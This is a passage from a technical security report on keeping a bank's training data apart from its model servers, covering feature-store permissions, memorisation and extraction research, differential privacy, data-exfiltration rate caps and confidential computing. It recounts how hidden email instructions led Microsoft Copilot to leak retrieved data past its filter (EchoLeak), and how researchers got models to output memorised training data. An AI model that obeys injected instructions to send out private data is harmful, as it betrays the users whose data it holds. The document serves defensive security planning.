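| Google Cloud | Those of BigQuery itself | One feature view | List them in a view |
| Azure Machine Learning | None in the feature store | The whole store | Put them in their own store |
| Feast | None in Feast | One feature view or feature service | Put them in their own view |

Amazon's column rules don't apply to the online store. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon SageMaker* shows that permission to fetch a record covers a whole feature group. An administrator can make the permission depend on a group's tags, but not on the feature. A program can request particular features, but AWS's *GetRecord* states that it gets all of them if it names none, so this option doesn't restrict an intruder. Since September 2026, programs have been able to update a single feature without rewriting the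 record, as AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Feature Store now supports individual feature updates* (2026) announced, but read permission still covers the whole group.

Databricks gives a model's account read access to an entire online table. Its own online store doesn't support publishing only some of a table's features, so the bank would have to create a six-feature table first. Customers who haven't moved to Databricks' current data catalog use an older permission system. According to Databricks' *Access control (legacy)*, those permissions cover only a feature table's description and settings. A user with no permission in the feature store could still read the data if separate table permissions allowed it.

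Google comes closest to what the bank wants. A feature view can list exactly the features the model needs, and Google Cloud's *Control access to resources* describes how to set an access policy on a single view.

Microsoft's Azure offers much less. *Manage access control for managed feature store* says that individual feature sets, Azure's equivalent of feature groups, have no access lists. The roles it recommends for people and programs that use features allow them to read the storage accounts behind both the offline store and the original source data. Anyone with these roles can open the files directly, so column rules in a query engine wouldn't stop them. Microsoft also lists narrower permissions to replace its broad data scientist role, but even these include permission to list the secrets that open the data stores.

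Feast is an open-source feature store that companies run themselves. Feast's *Permission* explains that its permissions apply to whole feature views, or to feature services, which package features for a model. An administrator can let a model server's account read the online store but not the offline one. But Feast checks no permissions by default. Once an administrator turns the checks on, anything that no rule matches stays open to every user, and when several rules match, Feast applies only the first. The feature servers and the registry server enforce permissions, so a program that uses Feast's software directly, with its own access to the databases, bypasses the checks. Feast's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* says that Feast's own services always accept requests from each other, so an intruder who took over one might be able to use the rest.

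### The bank's 40 columns

Suppose the bank's customer table has 40 columns, including name, address, date of birth, income and balance. The fraud model needs six features from it, such as the 24-hour payment count and the average payment. The table below shows what an intruder who took over the fraud model's server could read under three sets of permissions.

| Server's permissions | From the offline store | From the online store |
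|---|---|---|
| The whole table in both stores | All 40 columns for five years | All 40 columns, latest values |
| Column rules in the offline store only | The six features for five years | All 40 columns, latest values |
| The six features as their own online group, and no offline access | Nothing | The six features, latest values |

An intruder with access to the whole table can copy it in bulk. At 8 bytes a value, five years of daily rows take up about 5.8 TB, which a 400 Gbps connection could carry in two minutes if the storage could read that fast.

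Column rules that cover only the offline store do little to protect the bank. They hide the past values of 34 columns, but the intruder can still look up every customer's current name, address, income and balance in the online store. A bank on SageMaker that had turned on the new rules in May 2026 and blocked direct access to the files would still have this problem until it split its online group.

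The third arrangement protects much more and doesn't use column rules. The bank copies just the six features into a separate online group and gives the server permission to read nothing else. The intruder can then get only six current figures per customer, plus the customer numbers that serve as keys.

The bank also has to delete the old copy. On Databricks, the usual command for dropping a table doesn't remove an online table from the underlying database, so an engineer who used it could leave all 40 columns there. Databricks recommends a deletion function that does remove the table.

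The bank can also choose a separate encryption key for the online group. On SageMaker, any account that fetches a record needs permission to decrypt with the group's key. AWS's sample policy for the online store lets accounts use the key only through Amazon's service, so an intruder who found a stray backup encrypted with the same key couldn't use the server's permission to decrypt it directly. AWS doesn't support this restriction for offline stores, so a customer can't create a group that uses a key restricted this way for both stores.

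The server's role shouldn't have permission to write features either. An intruder who could change them might make an accomplice's figures look like a quiet, reliable customer's, so that the fraud model let the accomplice's payments through.

If the bank has many models, giving each one its own group gets complicated, because several groups would hold the same features and the copying job would have to keep them all current. AWS's *Quotas, naming rules and data types* lists a default limit of 100 groups per account, though customers can ask for more.

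The bank could instead divide the columns by sensitivity. One group could hold names and contact details, a second income and balances, and a third payment behavior. The fraud model would get access only to the third group. Each model might then have access to a few features it doesn't use, but the bank would have only three groups to maintain. A model that needed two groups could still fetch both at once, because Amazon's batch lookup covers up to 100 groups in one request.

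### Copying the store one customer at a time

The online store answers lookups by key, so an intruder can't ask for the whole group in one query. But they can ask for customer 1, then customer 2, and continue until they have everyone. If the intruder knows the keys, the time this takes is the number of customers divided by the lookup rate:

10,000,000 customers ÷ 1,000 lookups a second = 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours

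At 50 lookups a second, it takes 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days.

Amazon's default limits are far higher than either rate. An account can make 10,000 single lookups a second, enough to cover the bank's customers in about 17 minutes. It can also make 500 batch requests a second with up to 100 records each, enough to cover them in a little over three minutes.

The bank can set a lower limit by using the provisioned mode described in AWS's *Throughput modes*. The customer buys a fixed capacity for a feature group, and Amazon slows down requests beyond it. Fetching one record of up to 4 KB uses at least one unit of capacity per second, even if the program asks for only some of its features. If the bank buys 1,000 units, nobody can make more than 1,000 lookups a second from that group for long.

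The limit has to be high enough for genuine traffic. The bank's customers make 200 million payments a month, or about 76 a second on average, so a limit of 50 lookups a second would hold up ordinary payments. If traffic in the busiest hours is four times the average, the bank needs about 300 lookups a second, and an intruder using all of that capacity could copy the group in a little over nine hours. A limit of 50 might suit a service with less traffic, such as the balance lookups for the chat assistant.

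The limit also covers the whole group, so an intruder who used up the capacity would delay fraud scores for everyone, which the bank would probably notice. A patient intruder could make five lookups a second, raising traffic by less than 7%, and finish in 23 days. The bank could catch some of this by comparing the number of lookups with the number of payments, since each payment should cause just one lookup.

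These figures assume that the intruder has a list of customer numbers, which Amazon's online store can provide. AWS's *ListRecords* describes a request that returns the keys in a group, up to 100 at a time. Getting all the bank's keys would take 100,000 requests, made one after another because each needs a token from the previous reply. At 10 milliseconds each, that is about 17 minutes. A model server never needs this list, and AWS makes listing a separate permission, so the bank can leave that permission out.

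An intruder without the list has to guess keys. Amazon returns an empty result for a key that doesn't exist, so a wrong guess wastes only one lookup. If the bank has 10 million customers with eight-digit customer numbers, trying all 100 million possibilities at 1,000 a second takes about 28 hours. If the keys are random 16-digit numbers instead, only one in a billion is real, and the intruder would need around 12 days at the same rate to find a single customer.

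Random keys don't hide the customers whose payments pass through the server, because each payment comes with its key. The average customer pays about every day and a half, so an intruder who stayed for a week could see the figures for most active customers.

The bank can prevent the guessing by having the payment system send the six features with each payment, as it would have to for an isolated container. The server's role then needs no permission to read the feature store. An intruder still sees the features sent with each incoming payment, but can't look up anybody else's without also breaking into the payment system.

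### Hidden columns, missing columns and too many rows

A column rule hides the column it names, but other columns may reveal the same information. Suppose the bank hides the monthly income column, and two of the fraud model's six features are a customer's average payment and that average as a share of monthly income. If the first is $45 and the second is 0.015, the income is $45 ÷ 0.015, or exactly $3,000 a month.

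Changing the second feature to "low", "medium" or "high" would remove most of the detail, though it might make the model less accurate. The bank can also test for less obvious cases by training a small model to predict income from the six features alone. It can do this on the training side, where it has both sets of data. If the predictions are much better than guessing the average income for everyone, the features should have the same protection as the income column.

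Embeddings make this harder to judge. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model calculates to summarize something, such as a customer or a document, so that similar things get similar numbers. If the bank calculated one from all 40 columns, nothing in its name or values would show that it contained information about the address and income. Someone who had the embeddings and the real incomes of a few thousand customers could train a model to estimate everyone else's income. The accuracy would depend on the embedding, but the bank should assume that an embedding is as sensitive as the most sensitive column used to calculate it. The model's answers can reveal hidden data in a related way, even to someone with no access to the feature store.

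Another objection is that a strict split gets in the way of training, which needs columns that a server never uses, such as the fraud labels. The bank might also want customers' age and sex to check whether the model wrongly blocks one group's payments more often than another's. Data scientists looking for a useful seventh feature have to examine some of the other 34 columns.

Column rules are useful in the offline store. The training job's account can read the six features and the labels. A separate account for fairness checks can read age and sex, and almost nobody needs to read names. Data scientists can explore a sample of customer records that omits names and addresses. If an intruder got onto a training machine, the rules would limit them to the columns that the machine's account could read, provided that the account couldn't open the files directly. When the data scientists find a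 new feature, someone should review it before the copying job starts sending it to the online store, because a compromised server could then reach it.

Column rules also don't limit how many customers' data a server can read. The fraud model's server can read only six columns, but it can read them for all 10 million people, and a fraudster could use even a bare list of the bank's customers.

Row filters could restrict the training side, for example by keeping closed accounts out of a data scientist's results. They help less on the serving side, because the server has to score payments from any customer. The bank could divide its customers between five servers, each with its own online group and role, so that one compromised server would expose two million people instead of ten million. That helps only if an intruder can't get into the other four the same way, and all five would probably run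 the same software.

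## What can still be drawn out through the model itself?

Even if the fraud model's server has no route to the transactions and no credential for them, it holds weights that the bank calculated from them. Training can fit the weights to some records so closely that the model can reproduce them, which researchers call memorization. Memorized records leave the training side inside the model file that the release service signs.

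An attacker can exploit memorization in two ways. Extraction means getting the model to output its training data, word for word or nearly. Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive if, for example, the data covers only people in debt. Both attacks can work through ordinary requests to the model.

A model can also reproduce a sentence from its training data by guessing well. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers gave the language model OLMo 2 the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it continued them exactly. It matched the next 10 tokens for 7.5% of passages from its training data and about 1.8% of passages from after its training ended, so around a quarter of the apparent extraction was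 probably good guessing. For the next 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, which supports the usual rule of counting only matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

### Extraction since 2020

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues gave the first convincing demonstration on a large language model in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020). They had OpenAI's GPT-2 generate a large amount of text, then looked for samples to which GPT-2 assigned unusually high probability compared with a reference such as another model. Of the 1,800 samples they checked, more than 600 were word-for-word copies from GPT-2's training data. One gave a person's name, address, email address, and phone and fax numbers. Some of the extracted strings came from a single document, though training had gone through the whole corpus about 12 times.

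ChatGPT's chat training hid memorized text without removing it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that between 0.16% and 1.4% of the tokens that open models generated belonged to memorized passages, while ChatGPT initially appeared to repeat almost nothing. They then found a type of request that made ChatGPT drop its conversational style and produce text like that on ordinary web pages. By comparing this output with nine terabytes of web data, they recovered over 10,000 training examples for $200.

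Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. Two models complied immediately, while the other two needed many altered versions of the first request. The researchers counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The table shows their best result from each model for the first Harry Potter book.

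| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the results can't be used to rank them. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published after all four models had finished training, and none could continue it. In most experiments, they recovered 10% or less of the book, even though they had mainly chosen books that an earlier study had found to be heavily memorized.

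*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that models fine-tuned on some books could reproduce up to 85–90% of other books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts any five-word match, pooled over about 100 times as much generated text as the book contains. The prompts also included detailed summaries, which could give away some of the wording. Cooper, who also worked on the study with Ahmed, accepts that the longest matches in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, some hundreds of words long, are real extraction, and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning can bring out far more memorized text than researchers have found so far.

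A model can memorize much more than an outsider can get it to repeat. Cooper and Swanberg's team examined Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights are public, and found evidence that it had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3% was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. If a passage has a probability of 10⁻²¹, an attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take almost seven times the age of the universe.

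Limits on the number of requests therefore help against the bank's customers but do little against an intruder on the model server, who can copy the weights and search for likely text directly. Cooper and colleagues cite a method of this kind that recovers low-probability passages with about as much computation as 20 ordinary attempts.

### The support records in the assistant

Unlike bestselling books, the bank's support records don't appear in many copies across the web. But the bank fine-tuned its assistant on those records, so they make up a large part of the last data the model was trained on.

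Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested how often a piece of personal data must appear in fine-tuning before an attacker can extract it. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the data, each between one and 50 times, and fine-tuned four small models. Afterward, they gave each model the text that had come before a planted value and checked whether it supplied the value. (A phone number is much shorter than 50 tokens, but a model is unlikely to guess one.)

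Two of the models leaked at least half of the values that had appeared 10 times. A third reached that level at 50 repetitions, and the fourth never did. The test probably favored the attacker, because fine-tuning included a task in which the models picked out personal data. But a customer in a long dispute could easily mention the same phone number 10 times.

An attacker who knows more about a record can recover more of it. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) used Enron emails to test models that can fill in a gap anywhere in a text. Given everything in a message except the email address, one model filled in the exact address 1.4% of the time before it was fine-tuned on those emails and 40.5% of the time afterward. This is a worst case, but it could happen if the bank released its support records with the personal details blacked out, perhaps under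 a court order.

*Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) shows that even a short description of someone's situation can substantially improve an attacker's chances of recovering that person's details. The attack, on models fine-tuned on medical and legal conversations, needs the probability that the model gives each token. The bank can withhold these probabilities from customers, but an intruder on the server could read them.

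### How much can the weights hold?

A model can't memorize more than its weights have room for. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated this limit by training small models on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. Anything that a model could predict about them, it must have stored. They chose each token from 2,048 possibilities, which takes 11 bits to record, and put 64 tokens in each sequence. For N sequences,

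memorized bits = N × 64 × 11 − bits needed to record the same data with the model's help

The second figure comes from the probabilities that the model gives to the data, because likelier data needs fewer bits to record. As the researchers added sequences, the memorized total rose until it leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 8 billion weights could therefore memorize

8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 GB

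Models of this size can train on 15 trillion tokens. At about four bytes each, that is 60 TB of text, so the model has room for 0.006% of it. (Morris and colleagues put such a corpus at around 7 TB, but that would be less than half a byte per token.) Even with tenfold compression, the model would have room for only 0.06%.

The limit is uncertain. The largest model in the random-token experiment had about 20 million weights, so applying the result to 8 billion is a big extrapolation. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight from a similar experiment on another family of models. That would be 0.8 GB for 8 billion weights.

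Memorization is very uneven. If the model spread 3.6 GB evenly over the corpus, it would store about 0.002 bits per token, too little for anyone to extract anything useful. Llama 3.1 70B, however, memorized most of *The Da Vinci Code* but almost none of *Killer Instinct*, another book in its training data. Repetition is one reason. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) found that doubling the number of copies of a passage more than doubles how often models output it, and that they rarely output passages that appear only once.

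Rarity also matters, because a model can predict an ordinary sentence from general patterns but can predict a random account number only by storing it. The strings that Carlini and colleagues extracted included random 128-bit identifiers. The most exposed records at the bank are therefore likely to be unusual ones that also appear many times, such as the details of a customer with a long and complicated complaint.

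The limit does not protect the bank's assistant either. By the same estimate, its 70 billion weights could hold 31.5 GB, nearly eight times the 4 GB of support records, though the original training will have used much of that room. If the bank trained only an adapter with 100 million weights, the adapter could still hold about 45 MB, or around 11,000 full conversations.

### Was this person in the data?

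The fraud model returns only a score, so it can't reproduce a transaction. Membership inference is the more realistic risk. In the version used in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), the attacker trains many models of the same kind, some with a given record and some without it, then checks which group the target model's error on that record resembles.

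Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 such models, with up to a billion weights each. They measured the attack's success as the chance that it rates a random training record above a random outside one, so guessing scores 50%. The score stayed below 70% when the models had gone through the data once, as is common for large language models. In one comparison, training twice on half as much data raised it from 62% to 74%. Fine-tuning often goes through a small dataset several times, which makes this attack easier.

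They also found no connection between the records this attack identified and those extraction recovered, so the bank would have to test for both.

Evidence on fraud models is limited. *Training data membership inference via Gaussian process meta-modeling* (2025) used 984 transactions from a public card-fraud dataset to test whether an attack could tell if whole batches of them had been in a model's training data. The attack assigned an average membership probability of 0.81 to batches that had been and 0.25 to batches that had not. The test was small, and identifying a batch is easier than identifying one person. The bank's fraud model trains on every customer, so a successful attack on it would reveal only that someone banks there. The risk would be greater for a model trained only on customers who had fallen behind on loans.

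### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the finished model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let M be the training procedure, including its random choices. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

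A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. For example, let S be all the models that would give out a certain customer's phone number, and suppose that without the customer's record, the chance that training produces such a model is one in a billion. With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so adding the record raises the chance to at most about one in 130 million, plus δ.

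The usual method computes a separate gradient for each record at each training step, scales down any gradient that exceeds a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. This scaling, known as clipping, limits how much one record can change the weights, and the noise hides much of the remaining effect.

Because the guarantee covers the weights, it still holds if an attacker copies them. This protection is worth having because the bank is preparing for someone to take over the server, where the weights are, as well as for misuse by customers. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) counts it as a drawback, since outsiders see only a deployed model's answers and the guarantee protects against a stronger attacker than that. The objection is fair if customers are the only threat.

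*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with a billion weights, trained with differential privacy from the start, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google gave it the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages and detected no case in which it produced the next 50, even approximately. The table compares its scores, in percent, with those of two models that Google and OpenAI trained without differential privacy.

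| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a description continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compared the factual accuracy of text written by the same three models. On topics in AI, VaultGemma averaged 43.2%, Gemma 3 averaged 51.9%, and GPT-2 averaged 27.7%.

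The guarantee depends on what counts as one record, which for VaultGemma is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Copies of a sequence count as separate records, so if the same text appears three times, ε effectively triples to 6 and the limit rises from 7.4 times to about 400 times. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) warns that differentially private training is therefore effective only on data without duplicates.

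VaultGemma's guarantee also doesn't cover data that a company adds later, so the bank would need to apply the method to its own fine-tuning. Noor and colleagues tried this with ε = 5, at a loss of accuracy that varied between models, and extracted none of their planted values, even those that appeared 50 times. This is encouraging, but it shows only that their attacks failed. The formal guarantee covers each appearance separately, so for a value that appears 50 times ε is effectively 250, which guarantees practically nothing. Clipping without noise gave weaker protection. It raised the number of repetitions needed to extract half the values from 10 to 50 in one model and from 10 to 20 in another, but didn't raise it in a third.

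The bank could get a meaningful guarantee by treating all of a customer's conversations as one record and clipping their combined gradient. This would protect the customer however often they wrote in, although the assistant would probably be less accurate.

### Cleaning the data first

An easier step is to remove repeated and sensitive material before training. With deduplication, whether one record stays in the data depends on the other records, and an attacker can sometimes use that to learn about them. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* still recommends deduplication because leaving the duplicates in is much riskier.

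Removing duplicate conversations wouldn't catch a phone number that a customer gave in 30 different conversations, so the bank should also replace phone numbers, account numbers and addresses with neutral labels before fine-tuning. The assistant can learn how to handle a lost card without seeing the card's number. Software can find most such fields by their format, but it will have trouble with a message in which someone describes their divorce and names the bakery where they work. Differential privacy can help protect personal details that this cleaning misses.

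The bank can then run Noor and colleagues' test on its own assistant. It would plant invented phone numbers in the support records, fine-tune the model, and have the release service reject the model if it outputs any of the numbers.

### Models that can look things up

All these measures concern data in the weights. Many assistants also use retrieval, in which a program searches an index of documents and adds the best matches to the model's prompt. Others can call tools, such as a service that looks up an account balance. The model can repeat data from these sources word for word, however carefully the bank trained it.

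*EchoLeak* (2025) describes a flaw of this kind in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker sent the victim an email with hidden instructions. When Copilot later retrieved the email while answering a question, it could follow the instructions and include other retrieved data in its answer, in a form that made the victim's browser send the data to the attacker. The victim didn't have to open the email or click anything. Microsoft restricted outside addresses and had a filter to catch such instructions, but the attack got past both, partly by going through a Microsoft domain that the restrictions allowed.

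*The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026) attributes the problem to the assistant's inability to tell a user's request from retrieved text. A web tool gives an attacker another way to get data out. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that if injected instructions make the model put private data in a web address and open it, whoever runs that site receives the data.

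The bank's list of permitted destinations could stop a web tool from contacting an attacker's site, but it doesn't cover a customer's browser, so the assistant's web page also has to block all content from outside addresses.

The bank has the most control over what the tools can reach. If it put all its support records in a retrieval index to help the assistant find similar cases, it would put a copy of the training data back on the inference side. An index of help articles written by the bank's staff would be much safer. Where the assistant needs personal data, such as a balance, the lookup service should take the customer's identity from their login and ignore any customer number that the model supplies. A crafted message could then get the assistant to reveal only the logged-in customer's balance.

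## Should the boundary run between training and inference, or around the weights?

A boundary between training and inference leaves the weights, and any training records they have memorized, within reach of an intruder on the model server. Some organizations therefore draw their main boundary around the weights. The better choice depends mostly on whether theft of the training data or theft of the weights would do more harm.

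Some organizations therefore draw their main boundary around the weights. The better choice depends mostly on whether losing the data or losing the weights would do more harm.

### When the data matters most

Losing the data would be worse for the bank than losing the weights. Customers can replace a stolen card number, but not five years of payment history. If a thief copied the fraud model, the bank could make the stolen copy less useful by retraining the model on newer payments and changing its features. If the assistant was built on a model with public weights, anyone can already download most of what a thief would get, and the main loss would be whatever the assistant had memorized from the support records. A hospital or an insurer would probably reach the same conclusion.

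### When the weights matter most

A company that develops leading AI models may be in the opposite position. Much of its corpus may be text that others could also collect from the web, but the weights are very expensive to reproduce. A thief could also run the model without its maker's safeguards, which is the main concern in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a description of the security measures introduced with Claude Opus 4.

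The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, version 0.1, March 2026) proposes a boundary that would suit such a company. SL5, or Security Level 5, is the highest of five levels that the research organization RAND defined in 2024. It is meant to stop operations by the most capable states, comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

The draft places training, inference and fine-tuning together in a weight enclave, an isolated network for every system that needs direct access to the weights. All code must pass testing and be signed before it runs there. The enclave sits inside a larger network with no connection to the outside world. When AI models run research experiments, their code runs in the larger network, outside the enclave.

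Hardware at the edge of the enclave limits how fast data can leave. Even if an intruder controls the machines inside and nobody notices, copying the weights out should take impractically long. This works only if the weights are much larger than anything that has to leave. Where they aren't, Thiergart and colleagues call for other controls. To keep legitimate traffic small, they suggest removing the model's reasoning from its answers or summarizing results before they leave.

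The design has drawbacks. Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and enclaves can't connect directly to each other, so staff must use encrypted drives to move anything too large for the limit. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make training one model across several sites infeasible. The larger network also contains no publicly accessible systems. The draft is mainly for a laboratory that is close to automating its own research and gets more value from using its models internally than from selling access to them.

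The bank would be worse off if it copied this layout. The assistant's server takes messages from strangers, and it would share a segment with the machines that read the transactions. The limit on outgoing traffic wouldn't make up for that, because some of the bank's most sensitive data is small enough to get out without exceeding the limit.

### How long a theft takes

The shortest time in which an intruder can copy a file out is its size divided by the maximum rate. For one terabyte of weights and a limit of 1 MB per second, that is

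1,000,000 MB ÷ 1 MB per second = 1,000,000 seconds, or 11.6 days

The table gives the times for several files. The customer table has 10 million rows of 200 bytes each.

| What the intruder copies | Size | At 10 Gbit/s | At 1 MB/s | At 100 kB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a very large model | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 11.6 days | 116 days |
| The bank's assistant | 140 GB | 2 minutes | 39 hours | 16 days |
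| The assistant, compressed to 4 bits per weight | 35 GB | 28 seconds | 10 hours | 4 days |
| Customer table | 2 GB | 2 seconds | 33 minutes | 5.6 hours |
| Adapter with 100 million weights | 200 MB | Under a second | 3 minutes | 33 minutes |

A cap therefore protects large files much better than small ones. Even at 100 kB per second, an attacker could copy the whole customer table in an afternoon. The same is true of an adapter, which may be the only part of the assistant that the bank trained itself.

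An intruder can also compress the weights before stealing them, so a company that bases its cap on the original file size should assume the intruder would accept a slightly less accurate copy.

The cap can't be lower than the service's legitimate traffic, so it is weakest for the busiest public services. An average answer in the log that Nixon and colleagues studied is less than 2 KB, so 100 kB per second is enough for about 60 answers a second, or fewer if the server sends each answer in many small pieces with their own formatting. The whole platform's answers averaged about 320 kB per second over the year. Under a limit of 1 MB per second, an intruder could use the remaining 680 kB per second to copy a terabyte in 17 days. A platform with ten times the traffic would need a limit above 3 MB per second, and an intruder who used all of that could finish in less than four days.

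A separate limit on each machine helps if the intruder controls only one. Suppose the bank runs the assistant on 20 machines and limits each to 50 kB per second. Copying the weights from one machine would take 32 days. But the machines run the same software, so an intruder might get into all 20, take a different piece from each, and finish in 39 hours.

A cap also only delays theft, so someone still has to notice it. Fireworks AI took about a month to correct its first account of its breaches. In that time, an intruder limited to 100 kB per second could copy about 260 GB, which is more than the assistant's weights.

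Anthropic has introduced limits of this kind on traffic leaving the environments that hold its weights. Its position is harder than that of the closed laboratory in the SL5 draft because it serves the public. In May 2025 it called the controls preliminary and gave no rate. It expected to lower the limits until stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, and said it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection. Setting the limits had an immediate benefit, because the company had to work out what data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect attacks. Its later *Frontier Safety Roadmap* still lists preventing theft of its models among its security goals.

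Anthropic's 2025 measures were meant to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, among others. They did not cover states that target the company specifically, or insiders with lasting access to systems that handle the weights. Anthropic employees need a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval to get temporary access to the weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) suggests letting developers do ordinary work through restricted interfaces, so that fewer people can access the weights on their own.

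### Training and inference on one cluster

Some developers put training and inference together so that reinforcement learning can exchange weights and answers between them quickly. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters adapted public models for legal, tax and news work. The company runs training and the inference that training needs on a single GPU cluster. For the larger model, 128 GPUs updated the weights and another 80 generated answers to learn from.

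The cluster also keeps local copies of the datasets and models that its jobs use. Between February and August 2026, jobs read 16.13 petabytes of data, but only 0.28 petabytes came from the company's main cloud storage. Chen and colleagues estimate that this saved more than $1.4 million in transfer fees. The copies are on the same network as the inference servers, so an intruder on one of those servers might be able to read them, depending on the permissions.

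The strictest boundary in this design surrounds code that the model writes. During evaluations, that code runs in a separate cluster with no outgoing connections and no route to the company's internal systems. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a similar division in which the sandboxes are spread over several clusters.

Thomson Reuters makes an exception for small jobs. During training, the model can run simple commands on the GPU cluster itself, inside a container with no network or access to the machine's files. Code that escaped this container would be on the same cluster as the datasets, whereas code that escaped in the evaluation cluster would still have no route to them.

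The arrangement still keeps training and its data separate from the inference that users can reach, because training shares a cluster only with the inference it uses. A separate platform answers requests from across the company, using 11 independent clusters in four regions. Some of these clusters check users' identities and run tools but have no GPUs, while others only run models.

### Using both boundaries

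A company that sells access to its own model may want to protect both its training data and its weights. It could keep the training machines and the corpus in one enclave and only the finished weights and the servers that use them in another, with a separate limit on outgoing traffic from each. An intruder on a server would have no route to the corpus and could copy the weights only slowly.

The limit would also slow the company's own releases. A terabyte of weights would take 11.6 days to leave the training enclave at 1 MB per second. The SL5 draft would have staff carry the model on an encrypted drive. A company with less to fear from states could open a fast link for each release, but an intruder might use it too.

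The limit should apply only to outgoing data. If it were 1 MB per second in both directions, a server would need more than a week to load almost a terabyte of weights. Chen and colleagues report that loading that much often took 20 minutes or longer before they improved the process, and most of their models now start in about five minutes.

The bank can keep its boundary between training and inference and also cap the rate at which data leaves the assistant's segment. Suppose one customer in 100 uses the assistant each day and gets five answers. Those 500,000 answers total less than 1 GB, an average of about 10 kB per second. A cap of 100 kB per second would leave plenty of room for busy periods, and stealing the uncompressed weights would take at least 16 days. If the bank runs prefill and decode on separate machines, both groups have to be inside the capped segment, or the cap would slow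 the transfer of caches between them.

### Protecting the weights from the machine's owner

None of these boundaries hides the weights from whoever controls the machine that runs the model. If the bank rents its servers, that could include the cloud provider's staff. Confidential computing uses hardware features to run a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of memory that the processor encrypts and that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, can't read.

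Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a server can receive a model this way:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and keeps the decryption key in a key service.
2. The server loads the serving program into the TEE, and the hardware records hashes of the program's code.
3. The TEE sends the key service a document signed by the hardware, with the hashes and a newly created public key.
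4. The key service checks the signature and confirms that the hashes match an approved program. It encrypts the decryption key with the public key and sends it back.
5. The program in the TEE recovers the decryption key and uses it to unlock the weights.

A cloud administrator who copies the encrypted file gets nothing useful. But if the key service belongs to the same cloud account, someone who takes over the administrator's login could change the key service's rules and decrypt the weights. The owner can avoid this by running the key service inside the TEE, though that is harder to build.

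The weights also have to be on the GPU, which is a separate device with its own memory. Some recent NVIDIA GPUs can set up their own protected area. Jain and colleagues say these GPUs control access to their memory but don't encrypt it, so someone who could physically probe the chips might still read the weights. They put the added delay at about 10–20%, and note that if a model runs across several machines, one machine without the feature breaks the protection. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the makers' security claims exclude physical attacks.

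Confidential computing also doesn't protect against flaws in the program inside the TEE. The hashes confirm that the approved program is running, but they don't detect its bugs. An attacker could exploit a pickle flaw, for example, to run code inside the TEE, where the weights are readable. The intruder at NEAR AI may have read even confidential requests.

Someone could also tamper with the program before the owner approves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk showing that tools for building protected programs downloaded components over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker could have replaced them. They recommend using as few outside libraries as possible and making sure the same source code always builds into an identical file, so that others can repeat the build and compare. That advice is hard to follow for a language model server, because programs such as vLLM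 rely on a lot of other software and change often.

### Scrambling the weights in memory

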